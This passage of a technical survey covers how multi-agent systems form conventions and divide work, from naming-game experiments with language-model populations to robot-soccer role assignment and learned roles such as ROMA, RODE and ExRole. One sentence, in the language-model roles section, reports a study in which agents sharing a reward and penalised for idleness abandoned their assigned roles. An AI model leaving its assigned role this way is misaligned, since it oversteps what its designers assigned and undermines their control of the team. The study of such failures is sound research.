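In all of these populations, the agents care only about matching. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) gave agents conflicting tastes. Their 24 agents were model-free learners, which don't plan ahead but raise or lower the value of an action with experience, much as people form habits. Each agent had its own neural network and had to discover the rules of its world by trial and error.

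The world is a grid of berry patches in five colours. An agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can replant an unripe patch in a different colour, and berries ripen faster when more patches share a colour. The agents therefore do best as a group if they make the whole grid one colour, and any of the five colours works. By default, equal numbers of agents favour each of four colours, and none favour the fifth.

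An agent that eats whatever ripens in an evenly mixed grid earns an average of 1.2 per berry. If the whole grid turns into another agent's favourite colour, the agent earns 1 per berry, so it gains as long as the harvest grows by more than a fifth. But the first agents to replant give up eating time for a benefit that appears only if others join in. Once the convention is under way, an agent can let others do the replanting and only eat. Köster and colleagues call these the start-up and free-rider problems.

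Köster and colleagues count a convention as established when agents plant a colour that their own tastes would not predict. Their agents established conventions and sometimes switched from one to another, even working against their own favourite outcome where coordination required it. Which conventions emerged depended on the strength of the agents' tastes, how easy a colour was to see, the layout of the grid and the agents' ability to remove each other from the game for a while. The agents did this without common knowledge of the game and without reasoning about each other's beliefs, which game theorists have often treated as the basis of convention. Köster and colleagues think that some conventions, such as international treaties, probably do rest on explicit reasoning rather than habit.

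### Populations of language models

Language models can follow a game from a written description, so researchers can study how they form conventions without training them for the task. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. Anagnou and Salge (2026) describe the set-up in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. In each round, two agents from a population of 24 meet at random, and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't, so agents that choose at random lose an average of 35 points a round. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to maximise its own points and a list of its last five interactions, but no mention of a wider population.

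Each population reliably converged on one name, which varied from run to run. But some names won much more often than others, even where single agents showed no such preference. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli call this collective bias, and its direction differed between models.

They also tested whether a committed minority, a group of agents that always use an alternative name, can overturn an established convention. It can if it is large enough, and a simplified model helps explain this tipping point. Suppose ordinary agents use whichever of two names most of their last five partners used. If a tenth of the population is committed to the new name, an ordinary agent will meet three or more committed partners in five meetings less than 1 percent of the time, and the few converts soon change back. But converts also spread the new name while they use it. In a large population, once the committed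 group exceeds about 17 percent, the new name keeps spreading until everyone uses it. Language models don't follow such a simple rule, so their tipping points can be different.

In these experiments any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents in fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. They kept the same payoffs and used ten letters as the names. They tested eight networks with agents that remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, and ran each combination 18 times, for 432 runs in all. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds, which gave each agent about 200 meetings. The agents were copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, and answered without writing out any reasoning.

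After roughly 200 rounds, half of the runs were using three or fewer letters, but only a minority had reached a single letter by round 400. What happened after that depended on the combination of memory and network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the networks decentralised because they have short paths between agents and little clustering. They call the other four, which have tighter clusters or longer paths, centralised.

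| Network | Interactions remembered | Meetings that end in a match, last 50 rounds | Rounds until the number of conventions settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Long memories made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones settle almost five times as fast. But in a centralised network with long memories, each cluster soon settled on its own letter and kept it, and neighbouring clusters often kept different ones. Longer memories left more letters in use in both types of network, and centralised networks had more in use at every memory length. Short memories and a well-mixed network are therefore better for a designer who wants one convention for the whole system. Checking only how often pairs succeed would be misleading, because nearly nine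 in ten meetings can succeed while the population remains divided.

Agents that linked different parts of a network did worst. They met partners with conflicting habits, and those with longer memories retained more of the conflicting observations. Shoham and Tennenholtz found much the same problem with old observations among their far simpler agents.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the models' choices with two simple learning rules. Fictitious play, which predicts that an agent will choose the letter its recent partners used most, fitted the choices better than a rule based on which letters had brought the agent the best rewards. The gap was widest for the shortest memory. When they gave 240 of the same histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2 percent. Since the models agree on single choices,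 populations of them would probably behave similarly, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't run any.

### Does a population form its convention or remember one?

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the naming game and of conventions in general. Critics have argued that the results of Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli are therefore "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that an observer can't distinguish a new convention from a remembered one. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) concedes that more work is needed and points to preliminary results on how populations of models differ from single ones.

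Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate remembering how to play from remembering which name will win. A model might have learned from its training text that a group converges when its members copy their partners. The experiments don't rule this out, and we would expect such a model to fit fictitious play closely, as was observed. There is evidence against the model remembering which name will win. If the training text supplied the answer, a population should choose the same name every time, but in the naming game the winner varied. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also asked their model for a first choice 2,000 times with no history, and it picked the ten letters about equally often.

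Even so, slight preferences from training can influence which name wins, though they are too weak to determine any one agent's choice. Suppose each agent has a 55 percent chance of starting with name A over name B, and everyone then follows the majority of their last five partners. In a large population, A's share grows from 55 percent to 59, then to 67 and then to 80 as the agents' memories refill. In a population of 24, chance can easily reverse this, because about a quarter of the time fewer than half of the agents start with A. With 10,000 agents that practically never happens, so A almost always wins.

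Flint and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2026 follow-up study, which Anagnou and Salge describe. They tested four language models on 11 pairs of competing words. For large populations, they used simulated agents that chose words with the probabilities measured in the models. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' existing preference, but it sometimes created a preference among neutral agents or reversed the one they had, so testing a single agent does not reliably predict the group's choice.

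Anagnou and Salge argue that a regularity counts as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on different ones. By that standard, the 24 agents in the naming game formed a norm, though the collective bias makes it a weak case. A population above the critical size did not, because the models' inherited preferences and the way the agents influence each other had already fixed the result. They also point out that the experimenters told the agents what a match was worth. An agent that negotiates purchases for a company may be told only to "get a good deal", with no score for matching anyone. Its training then has to supply both the reason to conform and any preference for a particular convention, and the naming game doesn't test for that. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing groups of agents with and without explicit payoffs, and models before and after fine-tuning, to find out which of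 these motives come from training.

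## How are roles assigned when a designer defines them?

Unlike a convention, a role applies before the agents look for good joint actions. Vlassis defines it as a mask that makes some of an agent's actions unavailable in a given state while the agent has the role. For example, a soccer robot can't try to score while it is a defender, but it may shoot if it later becomes an attacker.

In his example, two agents want to go to the cinema together. Each picks a thriller or a comedy without knowing the other's choice, and they earn 1 if they pick the same film and 0 if they don't. Both-thriller and both-comedy are equally good equilibria. If agent 2 is under 16 and can't see the thriller, only both-comedy still earns 1. Agent 1 can then safely pick the comedy if it knows about the age limit, and the agents don't need a rule for ranking films.

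Here only agent 2 could have the role. In a team of similar robots, any robot could defend, so the designer also needs a way to decide which one does.

### Filling the roles in order

Vlassis gives an algorithm for this. The designer puts the roles in a fixed order, usually with the most important first, and writes a function that gives each agent a potential for each role. The potential is a number that says how well suited the agent is to the role in the current state. No agent may have more than one role. Every agent then runs the same steps by itself:

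1. Take the next role in the order.
2. Compute the potential of every agent that has no role yet.
3. Give the role to the agent with the highest potential.
4. Repeat until every agent has a role.

Assigning the roles is quick. A team of eleven needs 11 potentials for the first role, 10 for the second and so on, for a total of 66.

For a role that sends a robot to the ball, Vlassis suggests the potential exp(−λ‖x_i − x_b‖²), where x_i is robot i's position, x_b is the ball's position and λ is a positive constant. A robot at the ball has a potential of 1, and the value falls towards 0 with distance. The formula also works for other roles if we replace x_b with the position where the role should be carried out.

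Suppose λ is 0.1 and positions are in metres. The ball is at (6, 2), the defender should stand at (1, 2), and a supporting attacker should stand at (7, 4). Robot A is at (5, 2), robot B at (6, 4) and robot C at (2, 2). Robot B is 2 metres from the ball, so its potential for chasing the ball is exp(−0.4), or 0.67.

| | Chase the ball | Defend | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
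| Robot B | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Robot C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

If the roles are assigned in the order shown, A chases the ball, C defends because it has a higher potential for that role than B, and B supports. The choice of λ doesn't affect this result, because the nearest robot always has the highest potential for a role. λ does matter for methods that add up potentials for different roles.

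Once the agents have roles, they may still have several good joint actions to choose from. Vlassis has them apply a lexicographic convention to the smaller game that remains. In *Non-communicative multi-robot coordination in dynamic environments*, Kok, Spaan and Vlassis also assign roles first, then coordinate the roles with a coordination graph, which splits the remaining problem into smaller ones that each involve only a few agents.

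### What the greedy order costs

The algorithm is greedy. It gives each role to the best agent available, even if that agent would be more useful in a later role. Suppose robot A has a potential of 0.9 for role 1 and 0.8 for role 2, while robot B has 0.8 and 0.1. The algorithm gives role 1 to A, which leaves role 2 to B, for a total of 1.0. Swapping the roles would give a total of 1.6. The greedy choice gains 0.1 on role 1 and loses 0.7 on role 2, so it is better only if role 1 is more than seven times as important as role 2.

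Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *On Role Allocation in RoboCup*, examined how teams in RoboCup, the annual robot soccer competition, assigned roles. They pointed out that this is a version of the assignment problem, which researchers first studied to match naval personnel to jobs. The aim is to maximize the sum of each robot's potential in its role, multiplied by the importance of that role. Most of the teams used greedy methods. A common one repeatedly makes the assignment with the highest value among the remaining robots and roles. This achieves at least half of the best possible total.

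Gerkey and Matarić apply the same guarantee to teams that fill roles in a fixed order, which seems too generous. Suppose agent A has a potential of 0.01 for role 1 and 1 for role 2, and agent B has 0 for both. Filling role 1 first assigns A to it, for a total of 0.01, while assigning A to role 2 would give a total of 1. The guarantee fails here unless role 1 is important enough to make up the difference.

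The Hungarian method, published in 1955, always finds the assignment with the best total potential. Unlike a greedy method, it can undo an earlier assignment when a chain of swaps would improve the total. Eleven robots can fill eleven roles in 39,916,800 ways, but the method doesn't have to check them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of robots, and Gerkey and Matarić found it fast enough to use during a match. The resulting assignment isn't necessarily best for the team, because adding up potentials assumes that a robot's suitability for a role doesn't depend on who has the other roles. That is rarely true of robots that can get in each other's way.

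They left open whether teams would play better with optimal assignments, since greedy methods often do well on small problems. *SCRAM* (MacAlpine, Price and Stone, 2015) provides some evidence. Its method minimises the longest distance any robot has to travel, because a formation is complete only when the last robot arrives. If several assignments tie, it compares the second-longest distance, and so on.

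Suppose the defender's place is at 0 metres on a straight line, robot A is at 3, the ball is at 4 and robot B is at 5.5. A greedy method sends A to the ball and B to the defender's place. If B goes to the ball instead, it travels 1.5 metres and A travels 3, so both are in place after 3 metres rather than 5.5. In a million random tests with ten robots on a 100 by 100 grid, the longest trip averaged 45.8 under this method and 81.7 under a greedy one that always assigned the shortest remaining trip first. The average trip was about the same, 28.0 against 28.7. The greedy method therefore mostly lengthens the trips of the robots it assigns last.

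MacAlpine and colleagues also compared methods in simulated matches against the top three teams from the 2013 RoboCup 3D simulation league, one of which was their own. The table gives the average goal difference over 1,000 games:

| How robots get their roles | Apollo3D | UT Austin Villa | FCPortugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the longest trip | 0.710 | 0.007 | 0.469 |
| Fill the most attacking role first | 0.670 | −0.039 | 0.435 |
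| Fixed by shirt number | 0.604 | −0.012 | 0.356 |
| Make the shortest trip first | 0.530 | −0.044 | 0.315 |

Optimal assignment did best, but filling roles in order of how attacking they were came within 0.05 goals a game. That difference is little more than the statistical error. The greedy method without a role order did worse than never reassigning roles. For a soccer team, a sensible order of roles seems to provide most of the benefit.

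MacAlpine, Barrera and Stone (2012), in *Positioning to Win*, call an earlier version of the system a key component of the team that won the 2011 3D simulation league. The team won all 24 games and outscored its opponents 136–0. That record also depended on how well the robots walked and kicked, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about roles.

### Formations and agreements made before play

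One list of roles rarely suits a whole match, because a losing team needs more attackers. In the scheme that Buşoniu and colleagues draw from this literature, the designer therefore defines several formations, each with its own order of roles, along with rules for switching between formations.

The difficulty is getting every player to switch at once. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) describes simulated soccer in which all 22 players share one unreliable channel and each can hear at most one message every fifth of a second. Before the match and at half-time, however, teammates can tell each other anything. Stone and Veloso use these periods to set up what they call a locker-room agreement, a set of rules that every player remembers and applies during play.

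The agreement defined each formation as a set of eleven roles. Each role had a home position and an area around it, within which the player could choose where to stand. The team normally played 4-4-2, meaning four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards, plus a goalkeeper. It switched to 3-3-4 when it was behind by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, and to 8-2-0 when it was ahead by that many. Every player could follow the score and the clock, so they all switched together without sending messages.

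The agreement also covered set-plays, which are plans for situations such as corner kicks. A corner-kick plan might have five places to fill. Each player worked out which roles in the current formation should fill them by minimizing the total distance between the roles' home positions and the new places.

Stone and Veloso tested the design by playing a team with flexible positions and set-plays against one with the same skills but rigid positions and no set-plays. The first team won 34 of 38 games and lost one, scoring 223 goals to 82. Each feature also helped on its own. A team with only flexible positions won 26 games and lost 6, and a team with only set-plays won 28 and lost 5.

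Stone and Veloso chose the switching rule after playing the formations against each other. The 8-2-0 formation had the best ratio of goals scored to goals conceded, but it scored only 156 goals, about half as many as 3-3-4, so it was good for protecting a lead but poor for catching up. Following this rule in the semi-final of the 1997 RoboCup, the team switched to 3-3-4 while losing to a much stronger opponent, and Stone and Veloso thought the 6–0 defeat might otherwise have been smaller.

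Real robots also break down, so a formation may have more roles than players. *High level coordination of agents based on multiagent Markov decision processes with roles* (Spaan, Vlassis and Groen, 2002) dealt with this in Clockwork Orange, a Dutch team with a goalkeeper and up to three other robots. The team had separate strategies for when it had the ball, when the opponents had it, and when nobody did. Each strategy listed three roles in order of importance. The role of going for the ball or handling it always came first, and the role of a defender waiting in front of the goal came second. If one robot left the field, the team left the least important role unfilled.

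In this system a role removed some actions and included a policy for choosing among the rest. The team wrote this policy by hand and hoped to replace it with a learned one. Spaan and Groen, in *Team coordination among robotic soccer players*, report that during the later matches of RoboCup 2001 the team spent only 28 percent of its time in the attacking strategy and 53 percent in the strategy for a loose ball. This supports having more than one list of roles, although Spaan and Groen had no second set of robots for testing the alternative.

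### Robots that keep exchanging roles

At RoboCup 2001, role changes in the Clockwork Orange team were 2.5 seconds apart on average. Some of these changes were useful, since possession of the ball often changes. But when two robots are almost equally suited to a role, small measurement errors can make them swap it repeatedly and waste time moving back and forth.

Gerkey and Matarić trace the problem to the potentials, which usually leave out what the team loses when robots change roles. One remedy is to give a robot a bonus for the role it already has. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, suppose robot A is chasing the ball from 2 metres away, with a potential of 0.67. Without a bonus, B takes over as soon as it appears a centimetre closer. With a bonus of 0.05, A's score is 0.72, and B has to be within about 1.81 metres of the ball to take over. A larger bonus would make the roles more stable,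 but it would leave A chasing balls that B could reach much sooner.

The CS Freiburg team let two robots exchange roles only if both would be better suited to their new ones. This stops a pair from trading the same roles back and forth, but it can also block good exchanges. In the example with totals of 1.0 and 1.6, A would drop from 0.9 to 0.8, so it would refuse. Stone and Veloso let players move only into a more important position, unless chasing the ball had drawn them out of their own. Two players can't simply swap, because one of them would have to move to a less important position.

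Strategies can flip back and forth in the same way. In one match, Clockwork Orange's robots were unsure for about three seconds whether the opponents had the ball, so they alternated between two strategies. Robots that were already assigning roles ignored any new strategy until they had finished, which limited the disruption. For the German Open in 2002, the designers added a rule that the team could leave its defensive strategy only by winning the ball. The average time between role changes rose only to about three seconds, so most role changes probably had causes other than strategy flips.

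The method of MacAlpine and colleagues avoids needless exchanges without a bonus. If all robots walk straight to fixed targets at the same speed, every distance in the chosen assignment shrinks as fast as any distance can. No other assignment can become better on the way, so the robots have no reason to swap. Minimising the sum of squared distances doesn't have this property, because the sum falls more when a longer distance shrinks by the same amount. For example, going from 5 metres to 4 reduces the sum by 9, while going from 4 to 3 reduces it by only 7. In a real match the targets move with the ball, so some exchanges are still necessary.

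### Failures and wrong positions

All agents compute the same assignment if they have the same role order, potential functions, list of available agents and information about the state. They also need a shared rule for breaking ties between equal potentials, such as giving the role to the agent with the lower number. The designer can load the rules in advance, but each agent has to find out for itself where everyone is and who is still playing.

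Suppose robots A and B are both 2 metres from the ball, and each overestimates the other's distance by 10 centimetres. Each concludes that it is closest, so both chase the ball and nobody defends. If they underestimate instead, each leaves the ball to the other. Robots can reduce such disagreements by broadcasting their own potentials, so they all compare the same numbers.

Gerkey and Matarić expect the remaining disagreements to do little harm, because teams typically reassign roles about ten times a second. Frequent reassignment works for brief random errors, but a missing teammate or a robot that loses track of its position can cause trouble for longer. In the same Clockwork Orange match, the team's defender, Nomada, shut down and left the field. The other two robots, Caspar and Ronald, then briefly both took the role of attacker with the ball, though only Caspar had it. Ronald became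 the defender about five seconds after Nomada left.

Seven seconds later Ronald could no longer estimate its position accurately enough to report it. Caspar had received no update for a while, so it acted as if it were alone and briefly switched to the most important role for a loose ball. Spaan and Groen had designed the robots to do this when communication failed, since a lone player should go after the ball. The rule works badly if the teammates are still there, because every robot will take the most important role if the whole network fails.

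In MacAlpine and colleagues' method, players share what they know about positions, compute role assignments, and then vote on which assignment to use. Voting lets players with slightly different information act on the same assignment, but the method still depends on reasonably accurate position information.

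## Can agents learn to divide the work themselves?

The designers of the robot soccer teams defined both the roles and the formulas for assigning them. Agents can learn either part. Learning who should take a known role is easier, because an agent only has to compare a few existing options. To learn what the roles are, agents also have to discover how many kinds of work the task contains and what an agent should do in each.

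### Choosing among known roles

*Learning Organizational Roles in a Heterogeneous Multi-agent System* (Prasad, Lesser and Lander, 1995) gave an early method for choosing among known roles. A journal article, *Learning organizational roles for negotiated search in a multiagent system*, followed in 1998. The system, L-TEAM, consists of seven software agents that design a steam condenser together. Six each design one component, such as the pump or the motor, and the seventh criticises the results. If a design breaks one of an agent's limits, the agent sends that limit to the others so they can stay within it from then on.

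Four of the agents learn when to start a new design and when to extend one that another agent has started. They describe the current situation by three yes-or-no facts: whether any agent has recently received a new limit, whether any agent has recently lowered its standards, and whether the first phase of conflicts is over. This gives eight situations. For every role in every situation, an agent estimates three numbers:

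- the utility of the final design
- the probability that the team will complete an acceptable design
- how likely the role is to cause a conflict that makes agents share useful limits

The agent combines these numbers into a rating, which it uses in place of a hand-written role potential. After each attempt, it moves its estimates part of the way toward the outcome, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did with their Q-values. For utility and probability, the step is a tenth of the way, so an agent that gave a role a 50 percent chance of success and then succeeded would raise this to 55 percent. During training, agents choose roles at random in proportion to their ratings, so they keep trying all of them. After training, they always choose the highest-rated role.

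Prasad and colleagues trained the system on 150 design problems and tested it on 100 others:

| How agents get their roles | Average cost of the design | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|
| The designer writes them | 5,770.6 | 13.01 |
| Each agent learns one role | 5,616.2 | 15.01 |
| Each agent learns a role for every situation | 5,587.6 | 13.89 |

In a second comparison, the last cost was 5,566.6. On either figure, at least three quarters of the saving came from the simple discovery that the pump agent should start the designs and the others should extend them. The further saving from adapting to the situation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It also disappeared when agents ignored the value of shared limits or updated their view of the situation only every third cycle.

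The same approach works for robots that can't talk to each other. In *Learning to Role-Switch in Multi-Robot Systems* (Martinson), each robot starts with the same ready-made roles, such as foraging, and uses Q-learning to choose among them. Grouping actions into roles leaves the robot with far fewer options to learn about.

### Why agents with one network act alike

In most later work, neural networks choose the agents' actions, and often all the agents share one network. This speeds up training because the network learns from every agent's experience. But two agents that see the same thing get the same output, which is a problem if they should do different things.

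Suppose n agents in identical positions each have to take a different one of n jobs. If the network always gives the same answer, they all take the same job. If it gives probabilities instead, the best it can do is make all jobs equally likely, and the agents then divide the work correctly with probability n!/nⁿ. That is 50 percent for two agents and about 9 percent for four.

One remedy is to add each agent's number to the shared network's input. The network can then learn that agent 1 takes the first job and agent 2 the second. However, it may tie a job to a particular number, so what it has learned from agent 1 may not help when agent 3 has to take over. Giving each agent its own network allows more variety, but each network then learns from only one agent's experience. *R3DM* (2025) notes that methods which encourage individual behaviour often make coordination worse, and that separate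 networks need more training data.

A learned role vector is a short list of numbers that an agent computes from what it observes and that shapes its behaviour. It is a compromise between sharing and specialisation, because agents with similar vectors act alike and share what they learn, while agents with different vectors can act differently.

### ROMA: roles that match behaviour

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind. A network called the role encoder takes an agent's current observation and outputs a probability distribution over role vectors of three numbers each. The agent draws a vector from this distribution, and a second network turns it into the parameters of the network that chooses the agent's actions. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' Q-values into one value for the team, so that the shared reward can train all the networks.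 The mixing network comes from an earlier method, QMIX, and the agents don't need it after training.

Nothing so far makes the vectors correspond to a division of labour, since the network could simply ignore them. ROMA therefore adds two terms to the usual Q-learning error:

total loss = Q-learning error + λ₁ × identifiability loss + λ₂ × specialisation loss,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

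The identifiability loss is meant to tie an agent's role to its long-term behaviour. Another network predicts the agent's role distribution from its past observations and actions, and the loss is the gap between this prediction and the role encoder's output. A role that keeps changing from step to step is hard to predict, so keeping the gap small should make roles more stable.

Wang and colleagues derive this term from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They want an agent's history to reveal as much as possible about its role beyond what the current observation does. But the encoder computes the role from the current observation alone, so the history adds nothing and the mutual information is always zero. In practice, the term can only pull the two networks' outputs together. This may be why it made training steadier in their tests but, on its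 own, improved the results only slightly.

The specialisation loss compares agents in pairs, using a network to score how different their histories are. The loss favours pairs in which one agent's history predicts the other's role well or the two histories are clearly different. If it rewarded only the first condition, all the agents would end up with the same role. It also penalises differences, so the team doesn't split into more kinds of agent than it needs.

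The tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each unit is a separate agent with a limited view. In results from March 2020, with five training runs per method, ROMA did substantially better than QMIX and four other methods. On one of the hardest maps, a team of seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, which heals the others, fights a slightly larger enemy force. After 6 million training steps, the Medivac's role had become distinct from the others, and the team began to win. Between 6 and 10 million steps, the roles of the Marines and Marauders also became distinct from each other, and the team won more often. Without the two added terms, the team never won on this map.

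Roles also formed among identical units. When ten Marines faced eleven, their roles first depended on their positions, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. Later the roles depended on health, and the healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire away from injured ones. The specialisation loss mattered more than the identifiability loss. A version of QMIX with about as many parameters as ROMA did worse, so ROMA's gain didn't come from a larger network.

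### RODE: group the actions first

Seven months later, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, argued that learning roles from scratch might be no easier than learning without roles, because agents still have to search through all the joint actions. Their method first works out which actions do similar things:

1. The agents act for 50,000 steps. A network learns to predict what each action leads to, namely the agent's next observation and the team's reward, given what the other agents do. It represents each action by a vector, and actions with similar effects get similar vectors.
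2. A clustering algorithm groups these vectors. Each group becomes the set of actions that one role allows, and any action that fits no group goes into all of them.
3. A role selector gives every agent a role, which the agent keeps for a fixed number of steps.
4. Until the next selection, the agent chooses only among the actions its role allows.

This method uses a mask like those in the previous section, except that the agents learn what to mask. On one map, six units face 24 identical enemies, and each unit can choose among 30 actions. The method found three groups of actions: attacking, moving toward the enemy and moving away. A retreating agent therefore explores only a handful of actions. All agents choose their roles at the same moment, so they might all decide to attack the same type of enemy. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues train the role selector on the whole team's reward.

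RODE was tested on all 14 maps of the StarCraft benchmark in October 2020, with eight training runs each. After 2 million steps, it had a higher median win rate than QMIX, ROMA and the other methods on ten maps, including all nine rated hard or very hard. On the five easy maps, it typically needed more training than other methods, probably because those maps require little exploration.

They also removed parts of the method on the three hardest maps to see which mattered. RODE did only about as well as QMIX when every role could use every action and the Q-networks were ordinary ones, so a role selector alone is not enough. Assigning random groups of actions to roles didn't beat QMIX either. The benefit came mostly from restricting each role to actions with similar effects.

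Later methods kept roles within a shared network but changed how agents find them. *R3DM* lists several that derive roles from agents' past observations, and its own method uses a model that predicts what the agents' behaviour will lead to. RODE had already taken a step in that direction by defining actions by their effects. The StarCraft results for both ROMA and RODE date from 2020 and come from the methods' inventors, so they are better evidence of which parts of each method matter than of how the methods rank today.

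### Roles for language models

In most teams of language models, the designer still writes the roles by hand, for example by telling one agent in its prompt that it is the planner and another that it is the verifier. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, August 2026) derives the roles from earlier teamwork instead. Its teams have three agents that take turns searching documents to answer questions that need several facts. The agents share one language model with 7 billion parameters and have at most six turns.

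For MuSiQue, one of their two question sets, Liu and colleagues started with 64 recorded team attempts. They described each of the 323 turns in these attempts with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent had searched and whether it had found evidence. From these numbers, a network learned to predict what the agent would do next, whether it would find evidence later and how well the team would finally do. They grouped turns that the network represented in similar ways. A fixed scoring rule matched each group to a ready-made job title and instructions, which produced a Researcher, an Analyst and a Verifier. Finally, they trained the language model to act in these roles.

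The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on 200 test questions from each set:

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, roles from past teamwork | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Three agents, learned roles shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 |

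Hand-written roles did worse than no roles on both sets, so naming a planner, a solver and a verifier can hurt performance. The results for shuffled roles are harder to interpret. They were the worst option on MuSiQue, as we would expect if the right match is important, but they did better than no roles on the other set, so part of the gain there must come from something other than the match. It may come from the training, because Liu and colleagues gave their learned-role teams credit for individual turns as well as for the final answer, and they don't list this among what all the compared teams had in common.

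The learned roles did not beat the strongest alternatives when the agents had to search all of Wikipedia. R1-Searcher, a single agent trained specifically to search and built on a different base model, answered 47.5 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly. Dividing the work is therefore not necessarily better than training one agent well.

A designer also has to decide how much of the division to fix in advance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026), as one of 15 simulated scenarios in which groups of language-model agents can fail. In this role-allocation scenario, agents fail by duplicating each other's work because their instructions are ambiguous. The researchers repeated each condition several times, changed only how the agents interacted, and judged failure by a measure chosen in advance.

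Agents did well when the instructions assigned the work very clearly, because they followed them, and when the instructions were very vague, because they sorted out the work among themselves. They did worst when the instructions were in between. Huang and colleagues explain that under partial instructions, the agents' attempts to adapt clash with the roles they already have. For example, if the instructions make A the researcher and B the writer but don't assign fact-checking, both might do it, or each might regard it as outside its role. So a designer who can't specify the whole division may do better to leave it to the agents than to specify half of it.

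Incentives can lead agents to abandon even clearly assigned roles. In another of the scenarios, agents shared a reward and were penalized for being idle, and some left their roles to look for other work. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), most current teams of language models can't revise their roles after a failure, even when the cause is known.

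### When specialists cost too much

A specialised team is vulnerable if only one agent can do an essential job. Suppose a team of four has four essential jobs, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of breaking down. If each agent can do only its own job, the team covers all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. If any agent can do any job, and three agents are enough to cover all four, the probability is about 99 percent. Specialists would have to get about 21 percent more done to make up for this, assuming that a team achieves nothing if any job is left undone.

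How well a team copes with losing an agent depends on whether its agents share their skills. In RODE, agents share each role's policy, so another agent can take over by choosing that role. The Clockwork Orange robots could also take over from each other because they all had the program for every role. If each agent has its own network, its skills may be lost with it. Sharing doesn't help if agents differ physically, since a Marine can't heal others even if it has learned the Medivac's role. Agents also have to notice that a role is vacant. StarCraft units can learn to do this because they regularly lose teammates in battle, but a team that never loses anyone in training has no reason to learn it.

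Specialisation can also do more harm than good when nothing goes wrong. For example, RODE progressed more slowly on easy maps, and hand-written roles for language models gave poor results. The role selector also delays an agent's response to change, because the agent has to keep its role until the next selection. Selecting roles more often would make the team more responsive, but it would bring back some of the instability that the robot soccer teams had when they exchanged roles too often.

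### Is it a role or only a label?

An observer can find roles in almost any team. A soccer robot near its own goal looks like a defender, even if every robot runs the same program and would do the same in that position. To find out whether the robots really differ, we have to compare what they would do in the same situation.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first released in December 2025, offer a way to measure this. They distinguish five ways in which agents can differ: in what they observe, in how the environment affects them, in how they affect the environment, in what earns them a reward, and in how they act on what they observe. The distance between agents i and j in any of these respects is

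d(i, j) = ∫ D[Fᵢ(·|x), Fⱼ(·|x)] p(x) dx,

where x is a situation, p(x) is how often it occurs, Fᵢ(·|x) is how agent i responds or what it experiences there, and D measures how far two responses are apart. If two robots act identically in 90 percent of situations and differ by 1 in the rest, their distance is 0.1. For two robots with the same program it is 0, wherever they happen to stand.

Checking every situation is impossible, so Hu and colleagues use those that came up in training and have a neural network learn a compact description of each agent's responses. They tried this on four agents in two groups that had to move to landmarks. The measured distances were much smaller within a group than between groups, and the distance between groups grew as the researchers made the groups differ in more ways. A weakness of the method is that situations that rarely occur in training have little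 effect on the measured distance, so two agents that respond very differently to a rare event, such as the loss of a teammate, might still appear almost identical.

By this measure, ROMA's agents don't differ in how they act unless their observations include their identity. They all use the same role encoder, so two agents with the same observation get the same distribution over roles. A role in ROMA is therefore closer to a summary of an agent's situation than to a lasting trait. Roles still affect the team's performance, as the tests without the two loss terms showed, and a designer may care only about that.

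Another test is to move a role to a different agent and see whether the behaviour moves with it. Liu and colleagues did this with their trained teams, combining three speaking orders with three ways of assigning roles to agents in 3,600 attempts across two versions of the system. The Researcher searched on 96.6 percent of its turns, the Analyst on 85.8 percent and the Verifier on 61.3 percent. Knowing the role improved predictions of an agent's next action by about 19 percent, even for an observer who already knew which agent it was and how far the attempt had progressed. Behaviour also differed 48 to 60 times more between roles than between agents in the same role. This last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because all three agents were the same language model, but the test still shows that the roles are more than names for a particular agent or turn.

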